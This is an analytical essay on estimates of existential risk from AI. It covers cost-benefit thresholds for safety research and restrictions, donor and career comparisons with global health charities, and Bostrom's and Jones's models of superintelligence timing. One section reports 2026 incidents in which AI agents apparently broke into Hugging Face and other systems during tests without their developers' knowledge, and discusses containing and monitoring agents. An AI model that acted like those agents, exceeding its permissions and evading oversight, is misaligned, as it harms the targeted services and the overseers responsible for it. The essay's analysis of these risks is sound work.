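Agreement among estimates isn't always a sign of good evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The median was 10.0%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. Since the models learned from human writing, which probably included the earlier surveys, their agreement adds little evidence.

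Surveys about smaller AI disasters give much higher figures, but they don't agree either. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. They thought 18 of these each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The gap may be partly because their list included gradual harms such as unemployment, which could cost $100 billion without any single disaster.

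### The threshold reply

Defenders of the cost-benefit argument can concede that nobody knows whether the risk is 1% or 10% and still argue that the difference doesn't matter for policy. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $10 billion programme is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 117,000, or the probability of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 1 in 65,000. A commenter on Hanania's post similarly argues that policy should be very similar whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%.

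The table shows the reduction in risk for different baseline risks over the decade and different shares of that risk removed.

| Baseline risk for the decade | Programme removes 1% of it | Programme removes 10% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,000,000: fails | 1 in 100,000: passes only for extinction |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000: passes only for extinction | 1 in 10,000: passes |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000: passes | 1 in 1,000: passes |
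| 10% | 1 in 1,000: passes | 1 in 100: passes |

Only one cell fails outright. The 2026 panel's forecasts also support the programme, though less easily. If we count only deaths, a catastrophe that kills 10% of people is a tenth as bad as extinction, so the programme would have to lower the probability of such a catastrophe by 1 in 11,700. That is about 0.9% of the median expert's estimate of the risk before 2030 if progress is rapid, and about 11% if it is slow.

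Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a made-up number is still made up even if it is above a threshold. In one of their examples, one forecaster says 1% and another says one in a million, and there is no way to tell which is right. If the second is right, the programme can't be worth its cost. The share of the risk that the programme would remove is also a guess. The closest thing to an estimate comes from the study of 272 experts, who judged that practical safeguards would reduce the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 to five. But those catastrophes were much smaller than extinction, and not all of the safeguards would be part of a research programme.

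Someone who can't choose between the two forecasters should still think hard before rejecting the programme. If it would remove a tenth of the extinction risk, they would have to be more than 99% sure that the risk is one in a million rather than 1% to reject it on cost-benefit grounds. If it would remove only a hundredth, they would have to be about 91% sure. It is hard to be that confident while believing that nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the weights placed on the two forecasts are also invented. They are, but a government that declines to fund the programme is still betting that the risk is low, even if it never estimates it.

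One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay challenged their claim that restrictions on AI are likely to increase the risk, asking how they can say this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought policies should also help if the risk is high.

Another reader questioned whether AI has a baseline risk at all. People can ask what an asteroid would do if nobody tried to stop it, but a future without any work on AI safety is hard to describe, because companies make AI systems controllable to meet customer demand. Defining the baseline as the risk if nothing *more* is done avoids part of this problem, though forecasters then have to guess what companies and governments will do anyway. A commenter on Hanania's post points out that some low forecasts may already assume strict regulation. A government can't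 use forecasts that assume strict regulation as a reason not to regulate.

### Why restrictions need better evidence than research

The threshold reply works well for research because $10 billion is little money for the United States. It works less well for a policy that slows AI down. Suppose a restriction costs the country 1% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $3.1 trillion before discounting. To be worth its cost, it would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 380. That is less than 3% of the risk if the baseline is 10%, about a quarter of it if the baseline is 1%, and more than all of it if the baseline is 0.1%. Whether such a restriction is worth its cost therefore depends heavily on whether the superforecasters or the specialists are right.

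Narayanan and Kapoor don't clearly separate these cases in the 2024 essay. They warn that even a 1% risk of a catastrophe would lead governments to increase spending by orders of magnitude and to consider stopping AI development, as if the same evidence had to support both. But multiplying a small research budget would restrict nobody's freedom beyond the taxes that pay for it. AI researchers seem to see the difference. In the December 2024 survey, 72% wanted more safety research, but only 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% chose faster progress.

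Their later work focuses on restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread slowly through society and that people will keep control of it. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. *AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises their view as holding that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can stay safe by controlling AI systems even without giving them the right aims.

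Narayanan and Kapoor present normal technology as the median outcome and don't try to quantify the alternatives. They could be right about the median even if the chance of extinction is 1%. At 1%, the research programme passes in both columns of the table. So their forecast doesn't undermine the threshold reply, although it counts against drastic measures, which would impose burdens in the most likely future.

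In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government should need stronger reasons than usual to intervene if a measure is based on anticipated harm, burdens companies instead of the people who would misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also doubt that restrictions would achieve much, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They favor helping hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their software, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

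Spending of this kind resembles the pandemic defences in Shulman and Thornley's package, which would be useful whether or not AI makes pandemics more likely. Resilience is less convincing as protection against extinction, since an AI system able to kill everyone might also defeat the defences. *Radical Optionality* argues that because transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, and the uncertainty is deep, governments should concentrate on keeping their options open. They could spend modestly now so that they are able to impose restrictions later if the evidence improves.

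### The incidents of 2026

Some new evidence arrived this year. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report on a Bloomberg article. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says about 700 agents took part. Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* also mentions a May incident involving RubyGems, a software-sharing service, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal, both of which came to light later.

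The incidents show that AI agents can act together against a real target without their developers' permission or knowledge, which is one step towards a catastrophe. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from the frequency of small ones because the same physics governs both. The incidents don't support a similar estimate, because nobody knows how the frequency of break-ins relates to the frequency of attempts to kill people, or whether such attempts would succeed.

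The incidents should still raise most people's estimates, but evidence this weak can't bring people who started far apart into agreement. If such incidents are five times as likely in a world where AI is going to cause extinction as in one where it isn't, someone who started at 1% should now believe about 5%. Someone who started at one in a million should now believe five in a million, which is still too low to justify the $10 billion programme.

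Some experts have become more worried. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" in an interview quoted in the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. But he also said in that interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

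Researchers in general show less sign of a shift. The Forecasting Research Institute finished its survey before OpenAI's disclosure. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% of the 103 AI researchers surveyed by the news site Cybernews in early October wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. That is slightly above the 34% who favoured slower progress in December 2024, but the question was different and a sample of 103 is too small to establish a change of that size.

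The incidents strengthen the case for cheap precautions more than they help establish the probability of extinction. They give companies and governments a reason to monitor AI agents and contain them during tests, even if they think extinction is out of the question. These measures therefore meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of being worthwhile even when the risk is negligible. If companies also had to report every incident, researchers could at least measure how often agents escape control and whether safeguards reduce the number of escapes. The Institute for Law & AI warns that European reporting rules, if read narrowly, could let such incidents go unreported.

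## A single donor or researcher choosing between causes

A government decides for a whole country, whereas a donor or researcher makes a small contribution to work that many other people also do. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Brennan argues that a 10% risk of extinction is an ordinary probability, like the 1 in 7 chance of free ice cream at a library that gives it away one day a week. Someone who visits the library has that same 1 in 7 chance of getting ice cream, but a donor's chance of preventing extinction is not the same as the risk of extinction. An AI safety worker commented on Brennan's post that a typical person's influence on the risk could be vanishingly small even if the risk itself isn't.

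Thornley makes the same point with his story about the stranger who offers to rig God's coin. The stranger says the coin decides the fate of 10 bajillion people, so even a one-in-a-bajillion chance that he is telling the truth makes handing over the wallet worth 10 people in expectation. Thornley thinks people who work on AI have much better odds than this. He also accepts that a high baseline risk can show that a government isn't being mugged, since a government can plausibly do something about a large risk. He thinks it takes an argument to show that an individual can too.

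One donor's chance of preventing extinction could be very small. Suppose, for illustration, that $10 billion of AI safety work lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, and that every dollar contributes equally. A $5,000 gift is one two-millionth of the total, so it has a 1 in 2 billion chance of preventing extinction. Doing so would save about 8 billion people, so the gift saves four people in expectation.

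### One-in-a-million risks

People often act on very small chances without feeling tricked. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, gives the example of airline safety. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for it in simulators and plan for it before every flight. A pilot who skipped the planning would almost always land safely, but most people admire pilots who plan anyway.

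Lewis, who works on existential risk, proposes that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the chance is one in a million or higher. He considers 1 in 10 billion reasonably Pascalian and leaves open where the boundary lies between the two. The $5,000 gift's chance of preventing extinction falls within this range. On the same assumptions, a donor would have to give $10 million for a one-in-a-million chance.

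Voting suggests that much smaller chances can be worth acting on. Lewis cites estimates that the chance of casting the decisive vote is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. In an election with 100 million voters, that is at most 1 in 10 million. Someone who ignored every chance below one in a million would therefore have no reason to vote for the sake of the result in any electorate above 10 million. But in a larger electorate, more people benefit if the better party wins, which roughly offsets the smaller chance of deciding the result. The gift also combines a small chance with a large benefit, since it has a 1 in 2 billion chance of helping 8 billion people.

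The comparison isn't exact, because a vote for the losing side still changes the margin, which may affect how the winner governs, whereas extinction either happens or doesn't. The evidence also differs. Researchers can estimate the chance of a tied election from past results, and astronomers might be able to show that a new telescope had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing an impact. It would be odd to dismiss a well-supported figure just because it is small. The donor's 1 in 2 billion, however, comes from dividing a guess by a large number, so if the guess is a hundred times too high, the result is too.

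### Each act or the whole effort?

Ignoring chances below a threshold leads to bad everyday decisions if the threshold applies to each act separately. On Lewis's rough figures, crossing a road without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a person would never have a reason to look. If they crossed one road a day this way for 70 years, they would have nearly a one-in-five chance of being hit and injured.

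The same problem arises when many people each do a little. In *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Each system is very unlikely to work and costs a little to use. Suppose there are 10 million systems, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of stopping the asteroid. If the operators all ignore chances below 1 in 100,000, nobody launches and the asteroid hits. If they all launch, the chance that at least one system succeeds is above 99.99%.

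Kosonen concludes that ignoring small probabilities doesn't defeat longtermism. People who ignore them can consider what others are doing and ask whether the group has a real chance of success. This gives them reason to help stop an asteroid, but then they can't dismiss AI safety just because one gift is unlikely to matter. If they consider only their own contributions, their policy leads to disasters that they could easily have prevented, which is a reason to reject it.

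Her argument still requires the group's chance to be above the threshold. She uses Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate that $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. This is slightly above the threshold of the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet, who proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 144,768. It is below the 1 in 10,000 suggested by his contemporary Buffon, who chose that figure because it is the chance that a 56-year-old dies on a given day, which most people ignore. The $10 billion programme in the illustration meets both thresholds. Monton thinks the threshold is "subjective within reason" and uses one of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is low enough for the $5,000 gift to count by itself.

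Many contributions together must also have a better chance of success than one. If a billion people paid Pascal's mugger, they would have no better chance than one person, because he either has magic powers or he doesn't. AI safety is somewhere between the mugger and the asteroid. One project can succeed where another fails, so supporting many of them helps. But if no current method could control a superhuman AI system, more money for those methods will achieve very little.

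A commenter on a Forum summary of Kosonen's paper asks why a utilitarian should care about the group's chance of success. A donor controls only her own money, and the group's chance depends on a plan she can't carry out alone. One answer is *rule-consequentialism*, which tells people to follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. Another is *evidential decision theory*, which tells people to treat their own choice as evidence of what others like them will choose. If her gift is a sign that thousands of similar people will also give, she should expect a larger fall in the risk when she gives than when she doesn't. This works only if their choices are linked to hers. Some philosophers hold instead that a person can have a reason to help bring about a result even when it doesn't depend on her help.

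A donor who follows expected value doesn't need any of these theories, because she already counts a 1 in 2 billion chance in proportion to its size. The theories matter to people who would otherwise ignore such a small chance. Even for them, thinking about the group is only a reason to count the gift's small effect, and doesn't make that effect any larger. The whole programme saves 8 million people in expectation, and a $5,000 gift accounts for four of them.

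### Contributions that make things worse

Thornley agrees that anyone entering the field should also consider the chance of causing a catastrophe. In the discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, one participant was unsure whether past efforts on AI risk had done more good than harm, apart from building up the field. Well-meant work could backfire. For example, research that makes AI systems easier to control can also make them easier to sell, and developers can use the revenue to build more powerful ones. A campaign that slows the most careful company could leave a less careful one in the lead.

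If the $5,000 gift has a 1 in 2 billion chance of preventing extinction and a 1 in 4 billion chance of causing it, it saves two lives in expectation instead of four. If the chance of causing extinction is four-fifths of the chance of preventing it, the expected number falls to 0.8, and if the two chances are equal, it falls to zero. People in the field disagree about which projects increase the risk, so a donor has to judge whether a project's benefits are likely to exceed its harms instead of relying on its reputation.

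If a donor has no idea whether a project is more likely to do good or harm, she is in much the same position as Hiller and Hasan's Pascal, who has no reason to expect more from paying the mugger than from refusing. A modest reason to think that the project does more good than harm is enough to give it positive expected value, but the chance of harm may still cancel nearly all of the original benefit.

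### The cost of saving a life

For a donor who counts only people alive now, the obvious comparison is with the best global health charities. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates the average cost of saving a life through four programmes that GiveWell funded between 2022 and 2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for medicine to prevent malaria, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their babies, and $5,500 for bednets. A $5,000 gift therefore saves between 0.9 and 1.4 lives in expectation.

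In the illustration, the same gift to AI safety saves four lives, at $1,250 each. But if the $10 billion programme lowers the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, each life costs $12,500, and any of GiveWell's four charities is a better choice. AI safety costs the same per life saved as vitamin A supplements if the programme lowers the risk by 1 in 2,800, and the same as bednets if it lowers the risk by 1 in 4,400.

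A government can justify the programme much more easily. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the programme passes the US government's test if it lowers extinction risk by just 1 in 117,000. The table compares the two tests for a $10 billion programme.

| Reduction in extinction risk | Benefit-cost ratio for the US government | Cost per present life saved | Compared with GiveWell's charities |
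|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 120 | $1,250 | 2.8 to 4.4 times cheaper |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 12 | $12,500 | 2.3 to 3.6 times more expensive |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1.2 | $125,000 | 23 to 36 times more expensive |

The programme in the middle row would be an excellent use of public money but a poor use of a donor's. The government's test is about 40 times easier to pass than a comparison with vitamin A supplements, even though it counts only American lives and discounts them. The Forum post makes this objection to Carl Shulman's common-sense case for reducing existential risk. Donors who want to do as much good as possible should compare reducing existential risk with the best opportunities anywhere in the world, not with what the US government will pay to save Americans.

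The comparison changes if the donor counts years of life instead of lives. GiveWell's malaria and vitamin A programmes mainly protect young children. If a child they save lives for another 60 years, the four charities cost between $58 and $92 per year of life saved. Extinction would kill people of all ages, who would lose about 32.5 years each on average, a rough estimate made by subtracting the world's average age from its life expectancy. AI safety then costs about $38 per year of life saved in the favourable version of the illustration and $385 in the other. It is still cheaper than the charities in the favourable version, but by a smaller factor than when counting lives, and in the other version it is more expensive by a larger factor.

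Speculative estimates may also be too optimistic because of the *optimizer's curse*, which Brennan describes. When people compare several options using uncertain estimates, the one that looks best is often one whose benefits they have overestimated, and the problem gets worse as the estimates become more uncertain. Brennan uses this against reasoning about one-in-a-sextillion chances, but it also applies here. Many studies support GiveWell's programmes, while the 0.1-point reduction is only an assumption. If the donor thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that this assumption is right and that otherwise the programme achieves nothing, the cost per life rises from $1,250 to $12,500.

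These figures are averages, but the donor needs to know what the next dollar will do. One participant in the Forum discussion thought it reasonable to assume that each doubling of total spending on AI safety buys the same reduction in risk. Suppose that is true and the field has spent $100 million before the $10 billion programme begins. If the programme saves a life for every $1,250 on average, the cost per life rises from about $60 at the start to about $5,800 at the end, slightly more than for bednets. The participant said he had worked on cost-effectiveness analyses that made the same assumption, and that they generally found AI safety cheaper than GiveWell's charities per present life, but only for roughly the first $3 billion.

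Global health has diminishing returns too. GiveWell expects to make more than $1 billion of grants in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. If it uses up the cheapest opportunities, saving the next life will cost more than its average costs per life saved for 2022 to 2024.

### Published estimates

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated the value of preventing extinction if creating new people has no value. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes, spread evenly over the century, and that spending $1 billion a year would remove 1% of that risk. Assuming extinction would take 32.5 years of life from each of 7.6 billion people, he estimated that one year's spending would save about 330,000 years of life. In his model, the cost was $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200.

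That mean is probably the wrong figure for a donor who wants to save as many years of life as possible. Lewis's inputs are uncertain, and averaging the cost over all the possibilities gives extra weight to those in which the money achieves little. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 years of life gives about $3,000 per year of life, which is still more than 30 times what GiveWell's charities cost. Lewis also thought that reducing existential risk was a good buy compared with extra healthcare spending in rich countries, but probably not the best buy overall. He added that people should be suspicious if it were also the best choice for someone with a person-affecting view.

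The Forum post gives a more favourable estimate for AI. It combines Ord's 10% risk with an estimate by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. Thirty years of this spending would cost $3 billion and save 8 million lives in expectation, or one for every $375. The estimate is too optimistic if some of the catastrophes in Ord's 10% leave most people alive. The table compares these estimates with those that follow from Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions when only present people count.

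| Estimate | Risk this century | Cost of removing 1% of the risk | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI, survey median | 5% | $1 billion | $250 |
| Forum post, AI | 10% | $3 billion | $375 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI, cautious | 0.1% | $1 billion | $12,500 |
| Lewis, all causes | 1% | $100 billion | About $100,000 |

The estimates in the Forum post and Lewis differ by a factor of almost 300, although both count only present people, because the Forum post assumes ten times the risk and about a thirtieth of the cost of removing 1% of it. Neither cost is well established. For engineered pandemics, the post starts from a study that implies about $104,000 per life, which the study describes as conservative. It then uses $1,000 as a rough best guess, partly because the same work would prevent smaller outbreaks. A donor would rank pandemic work far below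 bednets using the original figure, but above them using the revised one.

All these estimates also treat everyone alive today as if they would still be alive when the catastrophe happens. One commenter on the Forum post pointed out that present people will age and die during the century, and others will take their place. Lewis concludes that someone who cares only about people who already exist should focus on risks in the near future. The correction is small if AI could cause extinction within ten years, but large if the danger is 60 years away, because most of the people it would kill are not yet born and their deaths don't count on this view.

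Concern for future people can reverse the ranking, but how much concern it takes depends on the estimated cost of saving a present life through AI safety. If that cost is $12,500, AI safety matches GiveWell's charities once the donor considers extinction 2.3 to 3.6 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. At $100,000, she would have to consider it 18 to 29 times as bad. Someone who expects 10^14 future lives will easily consider it that bad. Someone who expects a 20% risk of extinction in every century should expect only about 40 billion future lives, five times the present population. That is enough to justify the gift at $12,500 per life but not at $100,000.

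The Forum post also compares AI safety with animal welfare. It estimates that every $450 spent on animal welfare does as much good as saving a human life, but this estimate is especially uncertain because it depends on how much animals' suffering matters compared with people's. So even a donor who is confident that AI safety does more good than bednets may have another cause to consider. One commenter doubted that ordinary people would decide this way, arguing that few would need a calculation to choose protecting everyone they love over giving chickens bigger cages.

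### Choosing a career

Researchers contribute years of work instead of money, and how well the work suits them can matter more than the average value of a dollar. Suppose a researcher's 20-year career accounts for $5 million of the $10 billion programme, including her salary, computers and support staff. If the programme lowers extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, her share is a 1 in 2 million chance of preventing extinction, or 4,000 present lives saved in expectation.

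Most of those lives don't depend on her taking the job, because the programme would otherwise spend the money on somebody else. Her contribution is how much more it achieves with her. Suppose that in another job she could give $50,000 a year to bednets for 20 years. That $1 million would save about 180 people. To do more good as a researcher, she would have to achieve about 5% more than her replacement, or about 45% more if the whole programme lowers the risk by only 0.01 points. These figures leave out any good she might do in the other job itself and anything her replacement would do if she took the research job.

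She might also want to be fairly sure that her life's work helps someone. A million dollars' worth of bednets will almost certainly save many people, but her research will almost certainly not be what prevents extinction. Lewis compares work on existential risk with safety engineering, where a good engineer makes an unlikely disaster slightly less likely and nobody expects to be a hero. People who find that unsatisfying, or who aren't sure whether to act on chances as small as 1 in 2 million, can split their effort between causes. She could take the research job and give some of her salary to bednets.

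## Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long to delay superintelligence to make it safer if only people alive now count. In many cases his answer is a few years, a few months or no time at all. His 2003 argument, which counts all possible future lives, could justify a delay of millions of years if the delay made extinction less likely. Shulman and Thornley's calculation and Jones's spending model don't show whether slowing AI down to make it safer would be worthwhile.

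This is because people alive now are going to die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, might cure their diseases and even reverse ageing. Bostrom compares developing it to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will soon die of the disease without surgery. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use.

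### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for as long as they lived. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

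(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97.1%.

If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the condition is (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to 33.3%. Bostrom also considers the case where life after the launch would be twice as good, which raises the two limits to 98.6% and 66.7%.

These limits are high because the only alternative considered is never launching. They don't show that launching at a 90% risk would be sensible if a short wait would cut the risk to 10%. Launching at a 90% risk gives a life expectancy of 140 years, while launching at 10% gives 1,260 years to everyone still alive at launch.

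### Choosing a date

Bostrom therefore models the risk as falling as safety research advances. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best delay is eight months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%.

In Bostrom's model, the best delay is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily, so faster safety progress doesn't always justify a longer wait. With a starting risk of 50%, it is best to launch at once if the risk falls by only 1% of its level each year, because waiting barely reduces it. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the best delay is 1.7 years, because most of the danger is soon gone.

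Bostrom then adds four refinements:

- **Discounting.** If people care less about years further in the future, centuries of extra life lose much of their value, while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. A discount rate of 3% a year therefore moves the launch later.
- **Quality of life.** If life will be better after the launch, waiting costs more, so the launch moves earlier. This effect has a limit, because once the later life is much more valuable than the present one, all that matters is the chance of reaching it. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also starts to favour an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life sooner.
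- **Diminishing value of extra years.** Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom represents this caution with a curve based on research in health economics, which moves the launch later. The curve is fairly gentle. Without discounting, it makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years instead of 35 times, which lowers the limit in the simple model from 97% to 93%.
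- **A pause once the system exists.** Researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with safety work. Bostrom supposes that the risk would fall very quickly for a few months, fairly quickly for another year, and more slowly after that. It is then often best to pause for a few months or years after building the system and before deploying it widely.

The table shows the best delay, measured from the moment the system exists, for four starting risks. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above, except that the last row replaces the steady 10% rate of progress with faster progress at first and slower progress later.

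| Assumption added | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls by 10% of its level a year | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| Rapid progress once the system exists | 4 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |

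Considerable danger remains at the best launch date. In the fourth row, the launch has an 18% chance of killing everyone if the risk started at 20%, and about a 21% chance if it started at 50% or 80%. In the last row, the remaining risk is between about 10% and 25% for the same starting risks.

If safety work goes much faster once the system exists, it can also be worth building the system sooner. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system would normally take ten years to build, and the risk starts at 20%. If people could choose the pace, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 8.7 years earlier than they otherwise would. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

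Safety tests improve the decision further, because people can launch sooner if the system passes and wait longer if it fails. In one scenario, testing extends the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom notes that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

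The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old, ill or poor people have less to lose and may not survive a delay, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date overall moves earlier.

Bostrom says his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He leaves the perspective that includes future generations for later work. In a note above the version on the forum LessWrong, he adds that one would have to consider other important factors to decide which timing is best overall.

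He also doubts that anyone could carry out an ideal pause. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development might move into secret or military projects, or to less careful countries. Computer hardware would keep improving during the pause, so progress could be dangerously sudden when it ended. The pause might also never end. Bostrom is less worried about a pause in which the leading company gives up some of its lead to do extra safety work, since that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader is currently only a few months ahead.

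### What a year of delay costs

At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.76% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a one-year delay costs about as many lives as a 0.76% chance of extinction. The delay is good for present people only if it lowers the risk by more than that, or by about 1 in 130. (The bar is slightly lower if the launch is dangerous, because it might kill the people it was supposed to save. At a 20% risk, it is about 0.6 percentage points.)

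Whether a delay can achieve this depends heavily on the baseline risk. If the risk is 10%, a year of extra work would have to remove about a thirteenth of it. If it is 1%, the year would have to remove three-quarters of it, and if it is 0.5%, even removing all of it would not be enough.

The risk reduction needed to justify a delay also depends on how many years of life AI would add. If it would add only 20, someone who dies during the delay would lose 20 years because of it, while extinction would take an average of 60 years from each person. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.25 percentage points. If AI wouldn't extend life at all, a delay wouldn't shorten anyone's life, and present people would lose only the other benefits of having AI sooner.

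This calculation uses the actual death rate, whereas Bostrom's model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, more than three times the real figure. A constant rate has to be 2.5% to give an average of 40 more years of life. That average is right, but the model puts too many deaths in the early years. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, yet in the model 22% of people die within ten years. At the current death rate, between 7% and 8% would die in that time.

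The model therefore greatly exaggerates the harm of a short delay. In the first row of the table, where the starting risk is 20%, the model's best delay is eight months. With realistic death rates, which rise as the people now alive age, the best delay is about ten years, and the risk at launch is about 7% instead of 19%. So even someone who counts only present people, cares only about how long they live and accepts all of Bostrom's other assumptions in that row should wait much longer than he calculates.

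### Jones on growth and longer lives

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion about medicine from a different starting point. He first supposes that AI makes people richer without making them live longer. While society runs the AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but each year also carries a fixed chance of extinction. In the 2023 working paper, he shows that society should keep running it until

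value of a year of life = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk,

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, the right-hand side is 10, so people should run the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

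How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones first tries logarithmic utility, on which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If utility instead levels off towards a maximum, as economists often assume, the best period is only 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't run the AI at all under either kind of utility, because a year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption.

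Longer lives change this result. People value a fourth television much less than the first, but Jones points out that lower death rates are "in the same units" as extinction risk. A person gains the same thing by avoiding death from cancer as by avoiding death from AI. He finds that if AI would halve death rates, even people who put little value on extra wealth should accept an extinction risk of about 25%.

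This remains true even if society gives a lot of weight to future generations, because in this part of the analysis Jones considers only two options, deploying the AI permanently or never deploying it. Future people would also live longer if deployment went well, so their interests count both for and against it. If society could wait ten years and deploy a safer system, future generations would lose almost nothing and have a better chance of existing. Jones's result is therefore a stronger argument against giving up AI forever than against delaying it.

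His assumptions can also be used to estimate how much a delay must reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile if AI brings growth but not longer lives. Suppose that people have 40 years left, that consumption would grow by 10% a year with AI, and that it grows by 2% during a one-year delay. With the levelling-off utility from the 4.5-year case, the threshold is about 0.3 percentage points, less than half what it is when AI would prevent most deaths. With logarithmic utility, which places more value on great wealth, the threshold is about one point, so a person with those preferences has a reason to hurry even if AI won't help them live longer.

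*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden 2024) extends Jones's model to include a six-month pause. Houlden assumes that AI would raise growth to 30% a year and that the pause would lower the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases the pause does more harm than good because it delays the growth. It helps when the value of extra consumption falls slowly as consumption rises and either the discount rate is low or the pause brings the larger reduction in risk. Houlden warns against taking the numbers literally, and he later found an error in a separate calculation of the best length for a pause.

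### What present people want

Bostrom measures how long and how well people live, but people also want other things. They want their children to have good lives, and many want humanity to continue after they die, for the kinds of reasons that Scheffler and Frick give. Anyone who wants to respect the preferences of people alive now has to count these, even if future people have no claims of their own.

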